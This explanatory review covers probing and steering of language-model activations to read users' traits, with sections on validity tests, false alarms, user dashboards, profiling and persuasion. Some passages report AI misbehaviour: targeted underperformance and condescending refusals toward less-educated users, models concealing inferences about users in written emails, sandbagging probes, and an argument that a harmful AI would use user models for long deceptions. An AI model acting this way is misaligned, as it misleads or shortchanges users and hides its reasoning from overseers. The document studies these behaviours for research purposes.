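Steering is better evidence, because word counts can't explain why changing the activations changes the replies. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait and generated two replies to each, steering the activations towards contrasting groups, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then matched the replies to the groups, with a 50% chance of guessing right. It succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions when the researchers steered with the control probes, and on 80% to 93% when they used the reading probes. In one case, the model's original reply included both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status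 to low, its reply said that there were no direct flights.

The control probes steered better even though they were less accurate and scored below the wording baseline. The evidence for a user model in Llama-2-Chat therefore comes mainly from the steering and the group's later mediation analysis, and probe accuracies above 90% add very little. But the researchers steered strongly, at ten layers throughout the reply, so the doubt about ordinary conversations remains.

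### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can also do well by learning the task from its own training data, relying little on the model's representations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with labels that no language model could have learned. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

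A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the extra layer added 0.1 percentage points to the real score and 21.6 to the control score, which reflects memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% but the real score only to 97.2%. These results favour simple probes, though a linear probe evidently memorises a good deal too.

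*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is nothing like natural language, because its labels ignore context and the best possible model for it would only memorise them. A high control score is therefore a sign that the probe can memorise labels, and it doesn't measure how much the language model represents.

The same person can appear many times in data about users, just as the same word can appear many times in a text. The 40 students whom Park and colleagues recruited wrote 1,270 queries, or about 32 each. A probe trained on some of a student's queries and tested on the rest could identify the student from their habits and predict their usual rating. A control task would assign each student a fixed random rating, so any success on new queries would have to come from identifying the student. Testing only on people who are absent from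 the training data avoids the problem.

A probe's accuracy on its own training conversations is almost meaningless. Llama-2-Chat-13B represents each token with 5,120 numbers, and Chen and colleagues trained each probe on at most 3,600 conversations. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can nearly always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so they reported scores on held-out conversations.

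### The generator's style and the user's topic

Testing a probe on held-out conversations doesn't rule out that it reads the wording if the same model wrote all the conversations. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the invented users' age group from the conversations, and its guesses matched the assigned group 88% of the time. Garg's word-count classifier reached 98%. GPT-4 mostly confused neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. The classifier had trained on thousands of labelled examples, so it could learn how the generators write children and adolescents differently, which may not be how real children and adolescents differ.

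Generators also exaggerate to different degrees. The wording baseline for gender was 0.95 on GPT-3.5's conversations alone and 0.77 on Llama-2-Chat's. Readings of intent may be especially sensitive to the choice of generator. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites a finding by Kirch and colleagues that the way researchers generate training data matters most when a probe has to detect the intent of a model's response rather than its surface form. The same probably holds for users' intent, because a generator may signal that a character means harm in the same way each time.

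When a probe is trained on texts by real writers, it may pick up a text's language or topic instead of the writer's skill. The language-proficiency probes of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan lost most of their advantage over simple text statistics when tested on new collections, and the make-up of the collections suggests why. Only two of the 806 Italian texts were above the lower intermediate level, and only one of the 488 English essays by French speakers in another collection was below it. A probe could therefore infer a lot about a writer's level from which language the text was in. Many texts were also answers to exam questions that examiners set to suit the level, so the topic could indicate the level too.

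The topic of a question can reveal a chatbot user's expertise in the same way. Researchers who can't give every user the same problem can at least add the topic to the baseline.

### Clues and questions in the prompt

The text around a user's message can also reveal the answer. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, then removed the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as those in a system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Scores dropped by 8 to 38 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A probe for expertise could fail in the same way if the system prompts in its training conversations described the user as an expert.

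The Harvard group's reading probes may also detect an estimate that the model makes only when prompted to make one. The same may be true of the probes of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, who began every input with an instruction to assess the text's proficiency level.

Decoders need a stronger baseline than word counts, because a decoder is a language model and could recover the text from the activations, then answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared decoders with a copy of the same model given the original text instead of activations, on factual questions such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder trained with the LatentQA method and the text-only copy both answered 64% correctly. For Ministral-8B, the decoder answered 61% correctly and the text-only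 copy 68%.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on this reconstruction were about as good as the decoder's for most kinds of question. When a decoder contained facts that the model under study lacked, its answers tended to come from those facts. Experiments that change the activations but not the text, such as Choi and colleagues' test with the neurons for countries, guard against mistaking information from the text or the decoder for the model's view.

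### When the label differs from the model's belief

Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 people, who used a chatbot with a dashboard that displayed the readings. After six turns, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. This figure is hard to interpret because a dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college and beyond" would have been right at least 82% of the time. All 19 people had at least a college degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" age band, and 11 were women.

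Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which the dashboard was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behaviour, although they didn't count them. For example, one man received suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female.

Comparing a probe's output with the user's true trait can underrate a probe that reads the model's belief. Suppose a model is right about its users' expertise 70% of the time, and a probe reads its belief perfectly. The probe then scores 0.70 against the true labels. A word counter trained on those labels might score 0.75, which would give the probe a normalised score of (0.70 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = −0.2. The probe would still be ideal for an auditor who wants to know why the model replied as it did.

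The remedy is to use the revealed belief as the label for both the probe and the baseline, then test whether the activations predict it better than word counts do. The Harvard group's control probes might look better in this test than in Garg's comparison, but nobody seems to have run it.

### Rare traits and false alarms

As with the monitors for harmful requests, a probe can read what it should and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users intend harm. A probe flags 95% of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its *specificity*). Among 10,000 users, 100 intend harm, and the probe flags 95 of these. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. The share of flagged users who are real cases is

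95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

About five out of six flagged users are innocent. The accuracy figure doesn't show this. The probe classifies about 95% of users correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify about 99% correctly. Half of the flags would be correct if the probe wrongly flagged about 1% of innocent users instead of 5%.

A probe's percentages need the same correction. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If such a probe gives a well-calibrated reading of 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 that the user intends harm, but only in a population where half the users do. If innocent users outnumber the others by 99 to 1, the odds fall to 19 to 99, which is again a probability of 16%.

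A second flag on the same user would raise the 16% to 78% if the probe's errors were independent, but messages from one person tend to cause the same errors.

### Steering that works for another reason

Steering rules out a pure wording effect, but a successful push doesn't reveal what the direction stands for. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For small pushes, adding a vector v with strength α changes the model's output by approximately

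change in output ≈ α × J × v

where J is a matrix that records how strongly each output depends on each activation. Typically there are some vectors v₀ for which J × v₀ = 0, meaning that they have no effect on the output. Adding one of these to v gives a different direction with the same effect. In a toy model with two activations whose output depends only on the first, steering along (1, −0.5) and along (1, 3) does exactly the same thing, although the two vectors are more than a right angle apart.

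Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five output traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed its effect by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This is weak evidence, because the sum still contains the original vector, which could produce the whole effect.

Their other comparison is more relevant. They found a second vector for each trait by a different method, taking the direction along which the activations varied most. The two vectors were often nearly perpendicular, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. However, the effects would also be similar if both vectors did very little. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors even pointed in partly opposite directions and had similar effects, which is easier to explain if neither had much effect.

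A direction for something other than expertise could also produce the expected change in the model's replies. Fuentes and Mueller judged their expertise direction by the reading level of the replies, but they acknowledge that reading level also depends on other things. A direction for formal prose could raise it too, so a formality direction of the same length would be a better control than a random vector. If only the expertise direction changed which concepts the model explained, the case for calling it "expertise" would be much stronger.

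A direction can also predict well but have little effect on behaviour when used for steering. An informal audit, *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe*, cites a direction that predicted fairly well (about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance) whether a model recognised that it was being evaluated, but steering along it reproduced less than 5% of the behaviour. The audit found that most claims about such probes come without a causal test against matched controls.

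### Tests for a credible reading

The tests below are for probes meant to show the model's view of the user. A tutoring company that only wants to know its students' level can skip the tests about the model's replies.

1. The probe beats a wording baseline that the researchers chose in advance. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what models represent about a text's authorship, sets a good example with four baselines: counts of character strings, counts of words, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, and a probe on the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them. For expertise, the topic belongs in the baseline too.

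2. It still beats the baseline on new people, new tasks and, if the conversations are artificial, a new generator. The baseline has to face the same change, since a drop in the probe's score is hard to interpret without it.

3. The same procedure fails when the labels are random. *Represented but misread* shuffles them within each group of sources and compares models at a fixed depth, so that nobody can pick the luckiest layer for each one.

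4. The activations come from an ordinary message, with no question about the user and no system prompt that states the trait.

5. The labels come from outside the conversation. For expertise this means a knowledge test, and for intent something like an assigned role in a security exercise. A label that another language model inferred from the text is itself a reading of the wording.

6. The reading changes when the evidence about the user changes, and stays put when only the style or the subject does. Pairs of messages that differ in one respect can show this.

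7. The false positives have no obvious shortcut in common. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a way to check: train a second direction on examples that share features with the concept but lack the concept itself, and compare it with the probe's. If the two nearly coincide, the probe has mostly learned those features. For expertise, the examples could be beginners who use technical terms.

8. When the reading is wrong about the person, the model's replies follow the reading. They should do so more often than they follow the baseline's guess.

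9. Steering within the range of real conversations changes the replies as the trait predicts, and does so more than a random direction or a direction for style. Holding the activations still along the probe's direction also weakens the effect of what the user wrote.

10. The researchers report how many flagged users would be real cases at the rate expected in actual use, along with the reading for a neutral message.

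## Do such readings help a system adapt to its user?

What a chatbot infers about its user already shapes its replies, so it can adapt without a probe. A reading is useful to someone else, such as a user who wants to correct the inference, or a developer whose separate program decides how much each reply should explain. Both have simpler options, since a program can analyse the user's text directly and the chatbot can ask the user.

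### The cost of a wrong level

A cardiologist who is told what a pulse is loses a minute and perhaps some confidence in the chatbot, but misjudging a learner's expertise can do more harm. Park and colleagues cite the *expertise reversal effect*, in which teaching methods that help novices can hinder people who already know the material. If a chatbot takes an advanced student for a novice, the student has to pick out the new points from the familiar ones and may never reach the harder material. A novice taken for an expert gets a reply that skips steps and leaves terms unexplained, and may not know enough to tell what to ask about.

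Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, estimated how common such errors are in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They had GPT-4-Turbo rate each user's expertise from the user's messages alone, and then rate, from the replies alone, how much expertise the replies assumed. The second rating is indirect evidence of how expert Copilot took the user to be. The replies assumed too much expertise in 57.4% of conversations and too little in 4.2%. The first figure is probably too high, because users may know more than their messages show. GPT-4-Turbo rated 64% of the users as novices, and it would probably have rated the cardiologist as one too.

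Users seemed less satisfied when replies assumed less expertise than the users had. The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation, and it appeared only on complex tasks. Expert-level replies went with higher satisfaction among users at every level. This doesn't establish that overestimating people is harmless, because a language model also estimated the satisfaction, and a novice can be pleased with an answer they have misunderstood. The results are correlational too. A careless reply, for example, could both annoy the user and look as if it was written for a beginner.

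### A dashboard for the user model

Chen and colleagues tested a dashboard that lets people see and change a chatbot's internal representation of them. The 19 participants were mostly students or researchers with a background in science or technology. Each used three versions of the chatbot: an ordinary one, one that displayed the readings as they changed, and one that also had controls. With each version they did a different task, asking for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary or an exercise plan. When a participant set a trait, for example gender to "male", the system steered the chatbot's activations to match and the chatbot wrote its answer again.

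On a seven-point scale, participants rated their wish to see the readings in future at 6.1 on average, and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. They were also significantly more willing to use this version again than the ordinary chatbot. Ten of them linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its readings of them were correct.

The controls also gave people reasons to trust the chatbot less. Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing their own profile. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got more detailed answers after switching their gender to male. Another woman also got better answers that way and said it made her sad that they came from settings that didn't match her. If the answers are biased, this loss of trust is a good result.

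Some participants disliked seeing the readings. Five were uncomfortable that the chatbot made such inferences, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a person with little money might not enjoy having to enter "low" themselves. Averaged over all turns, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that with so few participants this difference could be chance. After one woman wrote that she didn't own any dresses, the dashboard showed her as a man with some schooling.

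The study measured what people thought of the dashboard and didn't test whether it got them better advice. It also had no comparison condition in which participants told the chatbot their age or gender. Five participants said they preferred the controls to writing long prompts, but a short form that added the same facts to the prompt would be just as convenient. However, the form couldn't show users a wrong assumption that they hadn't suspected. A man who asks what to wear to a party has no reason to mention his gender until the dashboard, or a suggestion to wear a dress, shows him that the chatbot has assumed he is a woman.

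### Evidence that the activations don't contain

A probe can't use evidence that isn't in the text, such as how the user types. ExPerT, which Park and colleagues tested on students, records how long the user holds each key, the time between keystrokes, typing speed and the number of corrections. It then gives GPT-4.1 a summary of these measurements for each word.

In one case, a student who claimed to be an expert asked for everything the chatbot knew about two ways of scheduling a computer's tasks. GPT-4.1 classified this as a novice's request for an overview when it had only the text. It answered "expert" when it also had the typing data, which showed that the student had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections. Typing is weaker evidence than text, though, since predictions from typing alone were off by 0.79 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for text alone.

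ExPerT then puts the estimated level in the prompt, with a description of how to write for such a user. In a follow-up study, 16 of the students rated three replies to each of 522 queries they had written earlier. The table shows their average satisfaction out of 5.

| Student's own rating of their expertise | No level in the prompt | Student's own rating in the prompt | ExPerT's estimate in the prompt |
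|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Overall, replies based on ExPerT's estimates scored 3.98 and those based on the students' own ratings scored 4.01, so the errors in the estimates hardly mattered. But a student can give a rating with one click, and ExPerT needed ten ratings from each student before it could make estimates. The students' ratings were also reasonably informative. On a nine-question quiz, students who called themselves proficient or expert at a task averaged over 7, while those who called themselves novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8.

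None of the replies was deliberately written for the wrong level, so part of the gain may come from the detailed writing instructions rather than from knowing the student's level. The conditions also favoured typing data. The students worked on laboratory computers and could not paste text, whereas many people use a chatbot on a phone. Park and colleagues warn that typing patterns also reflect fatigue, unfamiliar keyboards and motor impairments, which a system could mistake for ignorance.

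### Asking the user

*Clarify User Expertise* describes an agent called PASSING that asks questions before it answers. In one example, a user asks why large telescopes can see fainter objects. PASSING asks whether they know how light-gathering power differs from magnification, and the user says they thought a bigger telescope was mainly for zooming in. PASSING then asks how they would collect more rainwater, and the user guesses that a wider opening would catch more rain, and perhaps more light. PASSING rates the user as an "advanced beginner", the second of five levels, and explains that doubling the telescope's aperture collects about four times as much light.

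PASSING used a language model to work out in advance what to ask and how to phrase it, by analysing practice conversations with simulated users, some of whom refused to answer. It asked 1.2 questions on average. It correctly identified the level of simulated users in 77% to 87% of cases, depending on the language model and the set of questions. When ten graduate students played users of assigned levels, it was right in 56% to 77% of cases. Methods that asked no questions were right in 16% to 22% of cases.

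That last comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers took the users' opening questions from existing exams and assigned the levels separately. The wording should therefore carry no information about the level, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. In Garg's terms, the ceiling equaled the baseline, so a probe on the activations would have done no better. The test does show why asking the user can work better than any reading, since the answer gives the model new evidence and so raises the ceiling.

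The role-playing students had descriptions of each level and sample answers to follow, so real users would probably be harder to place. Even among these students, PASSING recognised only 12 of 33 simulated experts when it used GPT-4o as its language model, and it rated most of the others one level too low. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it recognised 23. One or two short answers may be too few to distinguish an expert from someone who is proficient.

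Users can also choose the level themselves. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people a chatbot with a slider that set the complexity of each reply from 1 to 5. Thirteen valued the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. Panigrahi and August also tested models on 98 scientific questions, checking whether the share of unfamiliar words rose at every step from level 1 to level 5. It did for 46% of the questions with the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with less than 1% expected from a random order. A chatbot may therefore write at the wrong level even when it has been given the right one, and a more accurate reading of the user would not solve that problem. Newer models may adjust their writing more reliably.

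### Writing a person's values into the activations

Steering is another way to give a model information about its user. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to compress a person's survey answers into 32 numbers, and a second to turn these into a steering vector for Llama-3-8B. The vector is added at layer 10, at every token, and the model's weights stay unchanged. During training, the second network learns to produce vectors that make Llama choose the answers the person gave to other questions. VISTA thus gets its information about the user from survey answers rather than from the model's internal representations, and it covers values, such as views on religion or immigration, rather than expertise.

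Xu and colleagues compared this with putting the same survey answers in the prompt. The table shows how often the model then picked the person's own answer to new questions. The last column gives the approximate score for always picking the most common answer, regardless of the person.

| Data | VISTA | Answers in the prompt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 848 people in the US and UK | 64.9% | 62.3% | 73% |
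| PrimeX, opinions and beliefs of 858 Americans | 63.3% | 62.9% | 62% |
| Food preferences of 300 simulated users | 61.4% | 51.9% | 50% |

On the World Values Survey questions that divide people most, VISTA's lead shrinks to 0.3 points, which is a tie. VISTA also ties on PrimeX. Its lead on food is large, but Xu and colleagues used a variant there that puts 16 learned tokens into the input instead of adding a vector at layer 10. So steering did about as well as prompting with real people's answers.

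In the last column, for the World Values Survey, always giving the most common answer beats both methods by at least eight points. VISTA's first network was right 78.9% of the time when it predicted the answers without Llama. It had learned a good deal about individuals, but much of this was lost when it was passed on through the steering vector.

Personalisation also made the model less accurate where a person agreed with the majority. On PrimeX, steering lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in these cases and raised it by 11.2 points where the person disagreed with the majority. Prompting had larger effects in both directions, with a loss of 7.8 points and a gain of 15.4. A tutor that adapts to expertise might similarly help unusual students while giving some typical ones a worse explanation than the default.

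VISTA does have practical advantages. It needs few answers because it chooses each question based on what the answer would reveal. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the benefit of a full set of answers. At layer 10, it also adds nothing to the prompt, whereas a written profile gets longer with every answer. The model may also repeat a written profile in its reply. When Llama wrote opinions on behalf of PrimeX participants with their beliefs about the world in its prompt, it repeated those beliefs in 78% of its texts, compared with 0.9% with the learned tokens.

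### A proposal for an editable long-term profile

The dashboard covered four traits in a single conversation. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, propose a tool called Latent Mirror that would do the same for everything an assistant has inferred over months of use. They have not built or tested it. In their example, a user notices that the assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks, and asks why. Latent Mirror searches earlier conversations and the model's internal features, and reports that the model may have inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user once mentioned. The user can then suppress the inference and compare the new suggestions with the old ones.

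Such tools are rare. Of the eleven existing interfaces that Huang and colleagues list, only three are for ordinary users, and only the Harvard group's dashboard shows what a model has inferred about the user.

A basic difficulty for the proposal is that a model's activations don't last. Anything an assistant keeps from one month to the next has to be stored elsewhere, usually as written notes or old conversations. Users can read and correct notes without access to the activations. Latent Mirror would be worth using for unwritten inferences that the model makes afresh in each conversation. To correct such an inference permanently, the system would have to store the edit and reapply it in every later conversation.

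Earlier results suggest such edits would be hard to get right. Steering one trait often changed others, so a user who edited out the illness might also change their apparent age. Steering towards "no information" strengthened stereotypes instead of removing them. Deleting the old message about the symptom might work better, if the tool could identify it.

### When to read and when to ask

The case for reading expertise from activations is currently weak. ExPerT and PASSING need only a prompt and a reply, so they work with closed models, whereas a probe needs access to the activations and has to be retrained for each new model. The estimates from ExPerT and PASSING are also easy to check, because a student can see the word "novice" in a profile, object to it and watch the next explanation change. A system can also ask users directly, since few people mind being asked how much statistics they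 know.

The case for using internal readings is stronger for traits that a chatbot can't politely ask about, or that it acts on without saying so, as recent Claude and GPT models did with the user's identity. Written profiles and clarifying questions don't reveal what the model assumes about these traits. An internal reading might, if it passes the tests for a probe.

A reading of expertise could still help a chatbot decide whether a question is worth the interruption. Take the probe from the toy example, which gave a 69% probability that the user was an expert. Suppose that an expert loses one minute on an answer written for beginners, and a beginner loses three minutes on an answer written for experts. The expected losses are

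beginner's answer: 0.69 × 1 = 0.69 minutes

expert's answer: 0.31 × 3 = 0.93 minutes

The beginner's answer is the better choice even though the user is probably an expert. If a question would establish the user's level in half a minute, asking is better than giving either answer immediately. Under these assumptions, asking is the best choice whenever the probability of expertise is between 50% and 83%. That probability must account for how common experts are among the chatbot's users. A classifier that uses only the text could be used the same way, so a company would have reason to use the probe only if it improved decisions about when to ask.

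## What do such readings add to the risks of profiling and manipulation?

A company that reads its users' expertise to decide when to ask a question can also store those readings and build similar records of users' income, health or political views. Some of the risk exists even without such readings, because a model may treat people differently based on what it infers about them even if nobody looks at its activations.

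Only someone who runs the model can take readings. For ChatGPT and Claude, that is the provider. For an open model such as Llama, it can be anyone with the weights and a suitable computer, including a firm that serves the model to thousands of customers. A shop that builds a sales assistant on a closed model receives only text from the provider, so it can't attach a probe. But it can instruct the model to guess each customer's income, and models often guess well.

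### Guessing traits from text

*Language Models Model Us*, an informal 2024 study, tested GPT-3.5 on essays from a dating site whose members had stated their own traits. GPT-3.5 received about 300 words per person and a question, such as whether the author was male or female. The table compares its answers with a baseline that uses only how common each answer is.

| Trait | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Brier score, baseline | Brier score, GPT-3.5 | Brier score, GPT-3.5 recalibrated |
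|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The *Brier score* measures the error in the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers:

Brier = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

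Here pₖ is the probability the forecast gives to answer k, and yₖ is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. A 50–50 forecast on gender always scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

GPT-3.5 did much worse at inferring writers' sexuality from essays than a program that labelled everyone straight. But after a statistical correction for overconfidence, its probabilities did clearly better than that program. They contained information that was not apparent in its raw answers, and a profiler with enough labelled essays could probably recover it.

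The cues were mostly indirect. Leaving out essays with words that gave away the author's gender lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. On students' essays about set topics, which are less personal than a dating profile, accuracy was still 80%.

A larger study of such guesses, published by Staab and colleagues in 2023, found that anonymising the text did little to protect privacy, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) describes an attack that learns about users without seeing the conversation, using only an AI agent's tool calls (the requests it sends to other programs). The attack succeeded about 26% of the time on 1,000 invented user profiles.

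### What a probe adds for a profiler

Garg's word counts came close to the published probes in accuracy, so a company that only wants to know who its customers are would probably gain little accuracy from reading the activations.

Reading a model's internal representations costs less than asking a language model about the user. If each question cost a tenth of a cent, asking one about each of a billion messages would cost $1 million. At the ratio that Kramár and colleagues reported for their misuse probes, the readings would cost less than $100. But a program that counts words is also cheap, and it works on text from any chatbot.

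Probes have a clearer advantage when a model doesn't state what it has inferred about a user, but other methods can also reveal the inference without access to the activations. *Synthesis Smuggling* (2026) studied how chatbots can hide such inferences in the emails they write. In 52 of its conversations, the user gave a cue to their gender. Asked an open question, a Qwen model named the right gender in 20 of these conversations and answered "unknown" in the other 32. The emails revealed the right gender in 43, and in the remaining nine, the model answered correctly when it had to choose. An answer of "unknown" was therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't infer the user's gender.

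Stored activations add a separate risk, because a company may delete conversations but keep the vectors, assuming they are anonymous. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tested whether probes could recover patients' recorded race from a model's representations of clinical text. It warns that a low probe score does not guarantee privacy, since a stronger method might still recover the trait.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

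OpenAI already acts on users' inferred age. According to its *Our approach to age prediction*, ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The signals include how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use it over time and what age they gave. OpenAI doesn't mention the chat model's activations, but its list may be incomplete.

A probe on a single conversation couldn't replace most of these signals, because a message's text doesn't show whether its author is usually online after school. The text can help with age, but age was one of the harder traits for GPT-3.5 to guess from essays.

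OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an account can move to the teen version if a new estimate suggests that its owner is under 18. The owner then gets an email, and an adult can restore the ordinary version by verifying their age. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager has to accept the restrictions or provide more personal information, but they know about the estimate and can contest it, unlike someone whose chatbot silently takes them for a beginner.

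### Worse answers for less educated users

The harm from a model's own inferences can be as simple as a wrong answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short descriptions of a user before 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. The descriptions varied the user's education, command of English and country.

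On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-8B all answered less accurately for users described as having little education than when given no user description. They also did worse for non-native speakers, and worst for non-native speakers with little education. On the science questions the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant.

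Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those given to less educated users. In some cases, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed outside their life experience in a small village. Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusals.

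Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may contribute, because raters who believe a misconception may reward answers that confirm it. They didn't test this explanation.

The experiment probably overstates what happens in an ordinary chat. A language model wrote many of the descriptions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions tend to be caricatures. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) finds that very explicit cues to a user's identity produce stronger bias than implicit ones. Tonneau and colleagues found that even the direction of a difference between groups can depend on the cue. The models are also old. But a chatbot with a memory feature may add notes about the user to the prompt, and these notes are fairly similar to the descriptions in the experiment.

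All of this can happen without anyone reading activations, but a reading could help explain it. Researchers could hold Llama's activations along the education direction at their usual value. If its accuracy recovered, the drop would come from the model's estimate of education. Otherwise, the cause might be something else in the description, such as broken English that the model imitates. Fuentes and Mueller found shifts in expertise scores between demographic groups, but these are too uncertain to show which explanation is right.

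### Does deceiving someone require a model of them?

*Language Models Model Us* argues that an AI system with harmful aims would be more dangerous the better it understood its users, at least when carrying out a long deception. The paper compares this to a con artist, who may lose a victim's trust for good by making one unbelievable claim. To remain believable for weeks, the con artist has to know what the victim already believes and how readily they believe new things.

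Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested a short version of this with a game. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four of the nine facts about what the proposals would do. Learning two particular facts of those four would win the target over, but learning all four would lead the target to choose a different proposal. The persuader either is shown what the target knows and wants or has to find out by asking.

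| Target | Persuader | Success when the persuader has to ask | Success when the persuader is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that responds only to facts | OpenAI's o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program that responds only to facts | People | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned preferences | OpenAI's o3 | 51% | No significant gain |
| Person with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |

The argument holds when the target is a program. Telling o3 about the target raised o3's success more than tenfold, because the program responded only to relevant facts. When o3 had to ask for this information, it asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts, which often ruined its chances of success.

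o3 persuaded people about half the time without being told anything about them. Moore and colleagues conclude that it can persuade by other means, such as rhetoric. But people also volunteer information that the program did not reveal, so o3 may have learned something about its targets during the conversations. The test was small, with 43 conversations in which o3 had to ask about its target and 35 in which it was told, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from being told. Newer models may also be better at asking.

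### When knowing the person helps

A persuader gains from knowing someone only if different people respond best to different messages. If e(m, t) is how far message m moves a person of type t, the gain from perfect knowledge is

gain = E[maxₘ e(m, t)] − maxₘ E[e(m, t)]

where E is the average over all the people the persuader talks to. The left-hand term picks the best message for each person, and the right-hand term picks one message for everybody.

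Suppose an audience is half novices and half experts, and that a personal story moves novices by 12 points and experts by 6, while a page of statistics moves novices by 7 and experts by 9. Sending everyone the story would move people by 9 points on average. Sending novices the story and experts the statistics would move them by 10.5, a gain of 1.5.

Targeting messages is less effective when the readings are sometimes wrong. Someone who gets the wrong message moves by only 6.5 points on average, so if a reading is right with probability a, the average shift is 10.5a + 6.5(1 − a) points. This beats sending everyone the story only if a is above 62.5%. Some readings of real users fall below that, such as those of Choi and colleagues' decoder, which scored 61% for gender.

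Experiments on donation appeals show the same risk. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

The largest trials found that personalisation makes models slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk to models about politics. Some of the models were given the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also trained on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the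 8.3 it achieved with a basic instruction to persuade. If one approach works best on almost everybody, information about the individual adds little to a model's persuasiveness.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), GPT-4 had access to its opponent's personal details and was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the debates where one side did better. That figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't show how much the personal details contributed.

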